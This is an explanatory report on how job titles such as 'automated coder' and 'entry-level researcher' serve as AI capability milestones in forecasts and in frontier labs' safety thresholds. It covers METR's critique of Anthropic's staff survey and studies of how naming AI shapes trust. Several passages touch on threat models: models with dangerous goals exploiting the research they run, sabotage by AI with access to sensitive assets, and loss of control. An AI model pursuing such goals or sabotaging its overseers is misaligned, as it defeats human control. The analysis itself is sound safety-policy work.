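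| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the automated coder, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the other two. The group calls the definition of the superhuman AI researcher rough.

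Defining milestones by preference avoids having to list everything an engineer does. It also removes the need for separate limits on speed, cost and the number of copies, because a company would consider all three when choosing. Engineers can still be valuable to a company that would rather keep its AI. Suppose a company's engineers could complete 100 projects a year without AI, its agents could complete 120 without engineers, and together they could complete 300. The company has reached the automated coder milestone because it would lose more output by giving up AI than by dismissing its engineers, but dismissing them would still cut output by 60%.

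OpenAI's November survey asked a similar question, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team to keep the agents. A company at the automated coder milestone would give up all of its software engineers to keep its agents. The bar for the superhuman AI researcher is also higher because the comparison is with a team of the best researchers in the world, who are usually better than a company's own staff.

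### How the milestones produce a date

To forecast the automated coder, the AI Futures Project has to estimate how much effective compute one would require. Its original model used METR's time horizons for this estimate. Lifland and colleagues came to think this method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

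By August 2026 they preferred coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they estimated how quickly the uplift minus 1 doubles. They then extended the trend until it reached the level they associated with an automated coder. For example, if uplift is 1.5 today and the part above 1 doubles every six months, uplift will be 2 in six months, 3 in a year and 5 in eighteen months.

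Coding is only part of research, so the models also include research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the full model, automation speeds up research, so the next milestone arrives sooner and speeds up research further. The model therefore needs an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research.

In a November study of Anthropic, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the doubling in the company's pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Assigning AI 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). For METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 times, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at about 1.2 to 2.4 times.

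Speeding up progress 1.7-fold would take more than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power. The chance of such a speedup by November was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's August model.

The November update used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
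| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are fairly close together, but the methods are not independent, because several rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on Anthropic's own figures. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, or if Anthropic's recent progress was unusually easy, many of the dates should be later. But the dates from simple extrapolations could be too late, because most of these extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation.

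### The November 2026 forecasts

After this update, all of its authors thought the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slowed AI development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

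Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now thinks that AI as good as the best humans at AI research is "only a couple of years away", possibly a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil discussed the subject with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, and the summary in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, allows a closer comparison:

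| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion leading to AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
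| Erdil | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

### How much they disagree

The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is for one occupation, while Erdil's date of 2040 is for full automation, so the 13-year gap doesn't measure how much they disagree. Erdil could believe that AI will replace AI researchers in 2028 and still expect the rest of the economy to take until 2040, although he may well not believe that.

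Patel and the AI Futures Project seem closer, but they also forecast slightly different things. Patel compares the ability of AI with that of the best researchers, whereas the group compares what a company could achieve with only AI and with only the best people. A million copies of a system slightly worse than the best researchers might meet the group's definition but not Patel's. If a system matched the best researchers but was extremely expensive to run, it might meet only Patel's.

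Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the world, since they gave different probabilities for the same event. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, and Kokotajlo's odds are better than even, so their odds differ by a factor of at least four. Erdil attributes most of this difference to their views on the software-only singularity. This is the idea that AI could keep making AI research more efficient through many rounds of improvement before the process stalled, even with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. He puts the chance of this within three years at 10–20%, because he does not think the evidence justifies a higher figure. Kokotajlo thinks that fully automated AI research would probably speed up progress a great deal, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly.

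A single disagreement of this kind about how AI research works could account for most of the gap between two forecasters' median dates. Suppose that an intelligence explosion would lead to full automation almost immediately, and that a forecaster gives it a 20% chance by 2029. If the forecaster also gives full automation a 37.5% chance by 2040 in the remaining cases, their overall median is 2040 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5). If they raised the chance of an explosion by 2029 to 50% and changed no other opinion, their median would move to 2029.

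Single dates can also mislead when readers don't know whether a date is the most likely year or the median. Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* to mean that AGI would probably arrive that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. For instance, if the chance of AGI is 20% in 2027 and 10% in each of the next eight years, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030, when the total chance reaches 50%.

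Some of the disagreement should become easier to judge soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by the end of 2027, while Erdil expects that AI will by then be able to beat any video game on the online games store Steam and control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 but progress barely accelerates afterwards, the AI Futures Project will have been right about when AI could do the job, and Erdil will have been right about the effect on progress.

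### Scoring a forecast

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compared the first predictions of the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. They calculated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between about 32 and 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

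These predictions could be graded because they included numbers, although the grade still depended on how the forecasters combined them. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while the median over individual predictions was 84%. A forecast about a job is harder to grade, because two people could agree on all the facts in January 2028 and still disagree about whether a superhuman AI researcher exists.

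A forecast that uses a job role to measure AI capability has to specify its human baseline, because "the best human researchers" could mean the ten most admired people in the field or the strongest team at one company. It also needs a success rate, because nearly any capable system will sometimes match an expert, and even the best experts sometimes fail. Without a cost limit, a company could claim success by spending $10 million on a project that a person could have done for $50,000.

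Somebody also has to judge the result. The AI Futures Project's definitions depend on what a company would prefer, but no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to test that preference. A company's executives could say what they would do, but they would have a commercial interest in the answer. An outside judge would need access to the company's systems and records.

Finally, the definition of a role has to stay fixed from the forecast to the grading. The AI Futures Project had good reasons to replace the superhuman coder with the automated coder in its models, but anyone who grades its 2025 forecasts should use the 2025 definition. OpenAI's research intern illustrates the risk of not fixing a definition in advance, because the company published its detailed definition together with its verdict. Exceptions also need definitions, because a forecaster can excuse almost any miss if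 "substantial deliberate slowdown" could mean anything from a two-week pause to an international treaty.

Patel's forecast that AI will match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years has a rough date but meets few of these conditions. A version that somebody could score might read:

> There is a 60% chance that an AI system will pass the following test by 30 November 2028. Before the end of 2027, AI researchers vote for the 20 best researchers in their field, excluding themselves. Each of the 20 starts a new project in early 2028, expected to take three months, and works without AI. The AI system gets the same starting problem and the same computing power for experiments, works without human intervention, and costs no more to run than the researcher's pay for those months. Three experts chosen by METR compare each pair of results without knowing which is which. The system passes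 if at least two of the experts rate its work as good as the researcher's or better on 10 or more of the 20 projects. All 20 projects count, including any that fail.

The 60% is only an example, because Patel gave no probability. When a forecast includes a probability, people can score it by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the system passes and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% would score 0.16 after a pass and 0.36 after a failure, and lower scores are better. An average over many forecasts is much better evidence of a forecaster's skill than a single score.

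Twenty projects are enough to rule out a weak system but not to measure a strong one precisely. A system with a 30% chance of matching the researcher on each project would pass only about 5% of the time. One with a 50% chance would pass about 59% of the time, so a system good enough to pass could easily fail. The test also covers less than Patel's claim, because the researchers choose the problems. To cover that part of the job, the system would have to choose its own problems, and the experts would have to judge whether they were worth solving, which might take years to become clear.

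## Job roles as thresholds in safety policies

A company that names a job in its safety policy has to decide whether AI has matched the people in that job. It can't wait years to find out, as a forecaster can, because the answer affects how it protects its models.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic defined a capability threshold as a level of ability, specified in advance, at which a model would pose meaningfully more risk under the existing safeguards and so would need stronger ones. If the company's staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, they had to act as though the model had crossed it. When a threshold was based on a job, they therefore needed evidence that the model couldn't do the job before going without the stronger safeguards.

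### Why AI research has a threshold

Most capability thresholds concern something dangerous in itself, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. AI research is ordinary work at an AI company, and Anthropic added a threshold for it only in October 2024. The company reasoned that models able to significantly advance AI development could bring changes faster than it could evaluate them. It also thought such models might give early warning of automated research in other fields.

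Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, describes several risks of automating AI research. An authoritarian country with a compounding lead in AI could gain a large military advantage over the rest of the world. Models with dangerous goals could exploit the research they were running, and in the worst case people could lose control of civilisation. Faster AI research could also bring forward many other risks from AI. Anthropic's "best working guess" was that automated research was the threat most likely to transform the world, though its staff had not agreed on a probability.

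### Replacing a researcher or assisting one

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each defined a capability threshold partly by reference to their own research staff. Anthropic's threshold applied to a model that could "fully automate the work" of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework described a model that would have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework described a model that could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Each company also had a threshold for the speed of progress.

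| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | One entry-level researcher | One mid-career engineer for every researcher | Any team of AI researchers |
| Role of the AI | Replacement | Assistant | Replacement |
| Limit on cost | None | None | Roughly the team's own cost |
| Speed of progress | Two years of progress in one | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially faster than in the past |

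OpenAI's threshold may be lower than Anthropic's, even though OpenAI's refers to a "mid-career" assistant and Anthropic's to an "entry-level" researcher, because an assistant can leave parts of the job to somebody else. A model that wrote excellent code but needed a person to plan its week could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's threshold is the most demanding because it refers to a team, which normally includes the people who decide what to work on.

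OpenAI's wording is also the easiest to compare with evidence about how people work. The company's November 2026 survey implied that the agents supporting each researcher replaced about two thirds of a colleague. If a mid-career engineer is worth about as much as an average colleague, the agents were most of the way to OpenAI's threshold. This is a rough estimate based on a hypothetical question. There is no similar calculation for Anthropic's threshold, because evidence that agents help researchers doesn't show that an agent could do a whole job.

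The word "fully" makes Anthropic's threshold particularly hard to reach, because a model could do 95% of a junior researcher's work and remain below it. AI often takes over most of a job's tasks long before it can do all of them, so much of the work could be automated before a model reached the threshold.

If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic's policy required security good enough to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing it, along with a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company had already adopted the corresponding level of protection for that model in May 2025, because of concerns about weapons. For later models with the same protection, the main new requirement would have been the written case.

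Governments also use career levels. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2025, sorts cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them, with levels that include apprentice and expert. AI models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024, and one model completed an expert-level task for the first time. This scale is easier to apply because the levels describe tasks, so the institute did not have to decide whether a model could hold an apprentice's job. But a reader who hears that a model works "at expert level" may think the institute tested much more than it did.

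### Ruling out an entry-level researcher

Anthropic had to apply its own threshold to Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. By then most of its automated tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in a set of exercises in improving machine-learning code. On a set of 45 hard software problems, it solved only about 21 on average.

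The most relevant test consisted of scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. The test's designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The test could therefore no longer rule out equivalence, but the score didn't show that the model could do the job, so Anthropic needed other evidence.

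To assess Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, a method it had also used for the Claude 4 models in 2025. The staff considered whether three months of work on the tools and software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic). Anthropic reported that none of them thought this more likely than not.

Their reasons mostly concerned the job as a whole. The model could not manage itself through a week of ambiguous work, and it didn't know enough about the organisation to decide what mattered most. Staff praised its "raw power" but found that it lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and was poor at changing a plan when it learned something new. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 might be approaching parity with junior researchers on well-defined tasks with clear success criteria, but that it was still far from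 automating all of the company's research.

The result became unanimous only after Anthropic contacted the five of the 16 who had first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It added that it expected such assessments "to become substantially more ambiguous in the future".

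METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's work and found that one of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR summarized the results more accurately, saying that one person had not answered and the other 15 had put the chance below 50%.

### METR's objections to the survey

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It was persuaded largely by its own tests and by months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

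The survey's most important fault was that its lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered every probability below 50%. If all 16 staff had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. A 40% chance that a model can replace junior researchers is far too high to support a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

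The survey's framing also leaned towards a reassuring answer in three ways, which METR called minor issues. The title referred to the safety level in question. Staff read in the introduction that their answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

The follow-up conversations could have had a similar effect, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied higher risk. Suppose six people misread the question, and three answered too high while three answered too low. Contacting only the first three would correct half of the mistakes and make the model look less capable than an accurate survey would. METR saw no sign that Anthropic strongly pressured anyone, but METR had received only summaries of the conversations.

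Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if they had been randomly selected from Anthropic's technical staff and none had thought the model met the threshold, as many as 17% of the staff could still have thought so (1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17, at 95% confidence). A larger survey would narrow this range, but it would still measure only what the staff believed.

METR had a particular reason to doubt those beliefs. In a trial it published in July 2025, experienced programmers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, although the tools had made them about 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial showed that people can misjudge even whether AI is helping them. It is probably even harder to predict what a new model could do after three months of improvements to the software around it.

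The survey was still worth conducting because researchers who had worked with the model noticed that it couldn't manage a week of ambiguous work, which the automated tests had not shown. Their description of this weakness is stronger evidence than the vote, because other people can check whether the next model shares it. Anthropic's mistake was to treat the vote as a measurement of a small probability.

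One limitation of METR's review was that Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR hopes to limit such rights to redactions in future.

### Faster research with nobody replaced

The threshold itself had a problem that even a perfect survey would not have solved. METR argued that ruling out full automation is not enough, because AI could greatly speed up research before it completely replaced any researcher. In its example, AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people decide the overall direction. Those people would still have jobs, but AI progress could become much faster and bring the dangers the threshold was designed for.

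In Anthropic's survey, the staff who judged that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior colleague also estimated how much it increased their productivity, and their median answer was 100%. If they were right, and if everyone benefited equally, 100 researchers would get as much done as 200 had before, even though the model had replaced none of them.

But doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double the speed of progress. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, the company thinks that even a fourfold increase in productivity would not double the speed of progress, because of diminishing returns. If the speed of progress is proportional to productivity raised to the power *a*, Anthropic's view implies that *a* is below 0.5, since 4^0.5 = 2. If *a* is 0.4, for example, doubling productivity makes progress about 1.3 times as fast,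 and doubling the speed of progress takes a 5.7-fold increase in productivity.

METR's argument therefore holds, but the median estimate of 100% does not by itself suggest a dramatic acceleration. The size of the effect depends on *a*, which nobody knows well. It would be lower at a company short of computing power, where extra productivity mostly adds to the ideas waiting to be tested.

A company could also cross a job-based threshold without much acceleration. If a model could replace an entry-level researcher but cost 50 times as much to run, Anthropic would have little reason to use it that way. The 2025 wording had no limit on cost, so the model would still have met the threshold.

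### From a job to a rate of progress

Anthropic's 2025 policy already had a second research threshold, which wasn't based on a job role. It applied if effective training compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth at 35-fold a year, so two years of growth would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold from its policy but kept one based on the speed of progress, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Its assessment of Opus 4.6 still relied on comparing the model with an entry-level researcher. The comparison was reasonable as a precaution, because a model that can't do a junior researcher's job is unlikely to replace a whole department. It is weaker evidence about the speed of research,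 for the reason METR gave.

A job comparison returned to the policy in April, this time with all of the company's research scientists and engineers. The July version from Anthropic adds that the models would have to do this work at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, a model can cross the threshold through "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in any earlier period of at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
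- The automation of research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The July version also includes an example of what doubling means. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold increase, not an 18-fold one.

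These conditions answer METR's objection fairly directly, since a company can now cross the threshold without replacing anybody. But they also exclude a case that many people would consider dramatic. Suppose the easy improvements run out, so that progress without AI would fall to half its usual rate, but AI doubles that rate. Progress would continue at its old speed, so Anthropic would not regard the threshold as crossed, even though half of the progress would depend on AI.

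Anthropic's reason is that this threshold should detect the start of rapid recursive self-improvement. If whatever is slowing research down keeps cancelling out the help from AI, there is a good argument that progress will continue at its current speed. This is a reasonable way to define a take-off, but it means a company could come to depend heavily on AI researchers while staying below the threshold. Anthropic partly covers this danger with a separate threshold for AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage, regardless of their job or the speed of research.

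Anthropic acknowledged in July that the threshold for research had "proven difficult to operationalize", and by then had changed the definition three times in five months. Each change had a stated reason, and fixing a bad definition is better than following it. But frequent changes make the threshold less useful to outsiders, who want to know before a model arrives what the company will do about it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because they will be tempted to find excuses when they are in a hurry to release a model. Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore thresholds that a model crosses harmlessly, and to take precautions against an obviously risky model that technically falls short of a threshold.

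The consequences of crossing the threshold have changed as well. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The 2026 versions separate Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't promise to follow on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, one of which is to launch ambitious research projects on security. Crossing the threshold would still trigger some firm requirements. For example, if Anthropic then published a heavily redacted risk report, it would have to share the full report with at least one outside reviewer, except for anything it had to remove for legal reasons.

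### The newer Claude models

The next assessment, of Claude Mythos Preview, came soon after the April change. Anthropic again surveyed its staff, this time with 18 participants, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*. The system card also gave examples of where the model fell short of the company's own scientists and engineers. The model beat the best human results on all of the automated research tasks, so the tests gave Anthropic even less useful evidence than they had for Opus 4.6.

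Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. *Section 2*, from the same online summary, explains that the model could not yet substitute for the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. Its abilities had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to advances by human researchers.

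Under a threshold based on speed, a sudden improvement counts only if AI helped to cause it. Determining AI's contribution may be harder than judging whether a model can do a junior researcher's job. If a person has the central idea while AI writes the code and runs 200 experiments, it is unclear how much of the improvement to credit to AI. Outsiders can check a benchmark score, but they mostly have to rely on the company to learn how an idea developed.

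Anthropic reported that the later Claude Mythos 5 "remains well below the capability level of our human engineers" in AI research and development. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, the statement is most useful as a claim that the model could not replace those engineers.

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which covered events up to mid-July. It included a new test called CoBench, built from problems that had come up at Anthropic and that its staff had already solved. A model has to find the root cause of each problem. Anthropic thought that a score of about 85% would represent a model able to substitute fully for its research staff. Mowshowitz gives the scores:

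| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2, an internal model | 62.8% |
| Mark for full substitution | 85% |

These scores understate how many of Anthropic's problems the models could diagnose, because the company had removed the ones that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. If it had removed 40% of the problems, for instance, and Model 2 could solve all of those, Model 2 could diagnose about 78% of the full set (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.628 ≈ 0.78). But finding the cause of a problem is only part of a researcher's job. A model could score 85% and still be unable to decide which problems were worth investigating, so the mark for full substitution depends heavily on Anthropic's judgment.

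Mowshowitz reports that substantial numbers of engineers had come to think Anthropic might be able to replace junior employees completely within several months. Under the 2025 wording, such answers would have made it very hard to rule out that the threshold had been reached. They matter less under the 2026 wording, because replacing junior employees is no longer enough to reach it.

Anthropic's research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) links the lower confidence to the saturation of the company's best tests.

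Anthropic also explained that it regards a doubling as an early warning. It worries most about effective compute increasing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase, as in the policy's example, this would be about 3 to 10 years of progress in one year.

METR estimated in October that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was probably the main cause. That is very close to the early warning, but the estimate had a wide range, and its comparison period may not be the one Anthropic's policy calls for. With this much uncertainty, whether the threshold applies depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. In the July 2026 version, the threshold for research applies only "if we determine" that a model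 has met it.

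## How job titles shape public expectations

A forecast or a safety policy can define its job titles at length, but most people come across the titles without those definitions, in a headline or an email about their company's new AI agent. The worry that such names mislead people is an old one. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticised colleagues for naming parts of their programs after abilities they hoped to create. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what he still has to show, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott called these names wishful mnemonics and suggested renaming the loop "G0034" to see whether anyone still believed that it understood.

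### Is "researcher" a wishful mnemonic?

If OpenAI had called its system G0034 and published only its success rates, readers would have learned that it finishes 35% of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks chosen by OpenAI's staff without help. Many would have concluded that it was a useful research assistant, but few would have concluded that it was a researcher. "Intern" therefore passes McDermott's test fairly well, at least as a description of the work.

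OpenAI uses "researcher" openly as a goal, for a system it plans to build by March 2028, whereas the programmer in McDermott's example named an existing program after the ability he hoped it had. OpenAI would make the same mistake if it gave the planned name to whatever system it had when the date arrived. The name matters much less in mathematics, because a system that had proved the Unique Games Conjecture would convince most people that it could do mathematical research, even if it were called G0034.

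In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to test. A machine can beat people on such a benchmark and still be far from having the general ability the benchmark is named after. Mitchell grants that this shorthand can be harmless among specialists. For example, IBM's scientists knew that Watson, their question-answering system, did not read as people do. But she thinks the shorthand misleads journalists and the public, and can influence how even experts think about their systems.

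The word "computer" was once a job title. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* recounts that from the 1700s it meant a person who did calculations for a living, and that NASA still needed human computers until the 1960s. Electronic computers eventually eliminated that job, but this was a tiny part of their effect on work, so someone who relied on the name in 1950 to predict what the machines would do would have foreseen little else.

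### The same system under different names

To measure the effect of a name, researchers have to change the name and keep the system the same. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues did this in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), where 140 participants each used a travel-booking chatbot to choose flights and a hotel for a trip from Montreal. Five hired customer-support workers secretly played the chatbot, without knowing what each participant had read about it.

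Before the chat, some participants read that the bot was modelled after a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", which other people had rated as competent. Others read that it was modelled after a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and a control group read no description. In a separate group, 80 other people each read one of the descriptions without using the bot and rated how likely they were to try it.

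| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Competent description | Incompetent description |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to try the bot (separate group) | 2.95 | 1.50 |
| Expected ease of use, before the chat | 3.10 | 2.41 |
| Ease of use, after the chat | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Willingness to go on using it, after the chat | 3.42 | 4.25 |

A grand description of the bot attracted more people than a modest one but left them less satisfied. Khadpe and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people judge a system against what they expected. People who expected a toddler were pleasantly surprised, while those who expected a professional were less forgiving when the bot didn't know something. The wording of the conversations did not differ significantly between the groups, so the descriptions seem to have changed people's opinions more than their behaviour.

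A follow-up with about 20 people for each description is more relevant to job titles because it included intermediate levels. Average willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 for "toddler", 3.55 for "young student", 3.45 for "recent graduate" and 3.35 for "trained professional". Only the differences between "toddler" and the other three were statistically significant. A research intern is probably closest to a recent graduate, so these results give little reason to expect users to be happier with an "intern" than with a "professional". But with so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

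The toddler description also worked well only because it understated the bot's abilities. The bot always performed like a competent adult, so users were pleasantly surprised.

### What people already compare AI with

People already have some picture of AI when they hear it given a job title. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked nearly 13,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their choice. They sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. Tools and brains each accounted for about 10% of the answers and search engines for 9%. Assistants and employees came next at 8%, ahead of children (4%), teachers (3%) and friends (2%). One participant described a "good to average personal assistant" who gets tasks right most of the time.

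The share of human-like metaphors for AI rose by 34% over the period. Cheng and colleagues counted a metaphor as human-like if a language model gave "he" or "she" a higher probability than "it" as a word for the AI. People compared AI to assistants, teachers and friends more often, and to computers and search engines less often. The metaphors also became 41% warmer, by a measure based on word meanings, but 8% less suggestive of competence. AI has improved greatly since August 2024, so the fall in implied competence may have reversed.

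The metaphors helped to predict how much people trusted AI, but this doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust. Someone may call AI a teacher because they already trust it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 470 Americans to watch a video of under five minutes presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Everyone then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

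People who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos did not change these beliefs, although they affected people's trust in the models. Nine months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and got the same result. They also found that people who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

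The results may not carry over fully to job titles, because a companion is different from a colleague. But interns also have intentions and get tired, so a title that brings a person to mind could well encourage the same beliefs. The reduced reliance on contradictory answers perhaps matters more in practice, because it suggests that a less human description can make people more careful.

### Calling an agent an employee

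Some companies give their AI agents names, job descriptions and places on the organisation chart. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

Wiles and colleagues then tested how this affects error checking. They gave managers 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five job descriptions or five budget reports, all containing deliberate errors. One group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool. A second group read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third read that the author was Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The documents were identical across the groups. The study obtained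 usable results from 813 managers.

Across the whole sample, the author's description made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes, but it did make a difference among managers whose companies already had AI on their organization charts. Wiles and colleagues scored accuracy from 0 to 1, combining the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's corrections that were right. Managers in this subgroup averaged 0.44 when reviewing the AI tool's work and about 0.37 when reviewing the AI employee's, which is 16% lower. They did not review the human employee's work as poorly.

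The same managers were also much more likely to ask for a further review, at about 72% for the AI employee compared with 50% for the AI tool. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* quotes Wiles's explanation that they were "just kind of kicking it down the road". A more charitable explanation is that some managers knew they had checked badly and were right to ask, because the experiment paid them for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught most.

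The subgroup result calls for some caution. If the subgroup made up 23% of the sample, only about 60 of its managers saw each description. The researchers couldn't assign managers to companies at random, though they found no similar pattern by company size, industry or managers' own use of AI. The descriptions also differed in more than the name, since managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. It is reasonable to check a familiar colleague's work less, but the human Alex had also been there for six months, so familiarity doesn't fully explain the result.

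Much of the publicity left out these limits. A summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports that managers caught 18% fewer errors when the AI was called an employee, but doesn't mention that this applied to only a minority of them. Fortune (2026) also described the effect as if it applied to all the managers. Krass did explain in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that the overall differences were not statistically significant. More accurately, calling an AI an employee makes little difference unless the company already treats it as one.

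### Who takes the blame

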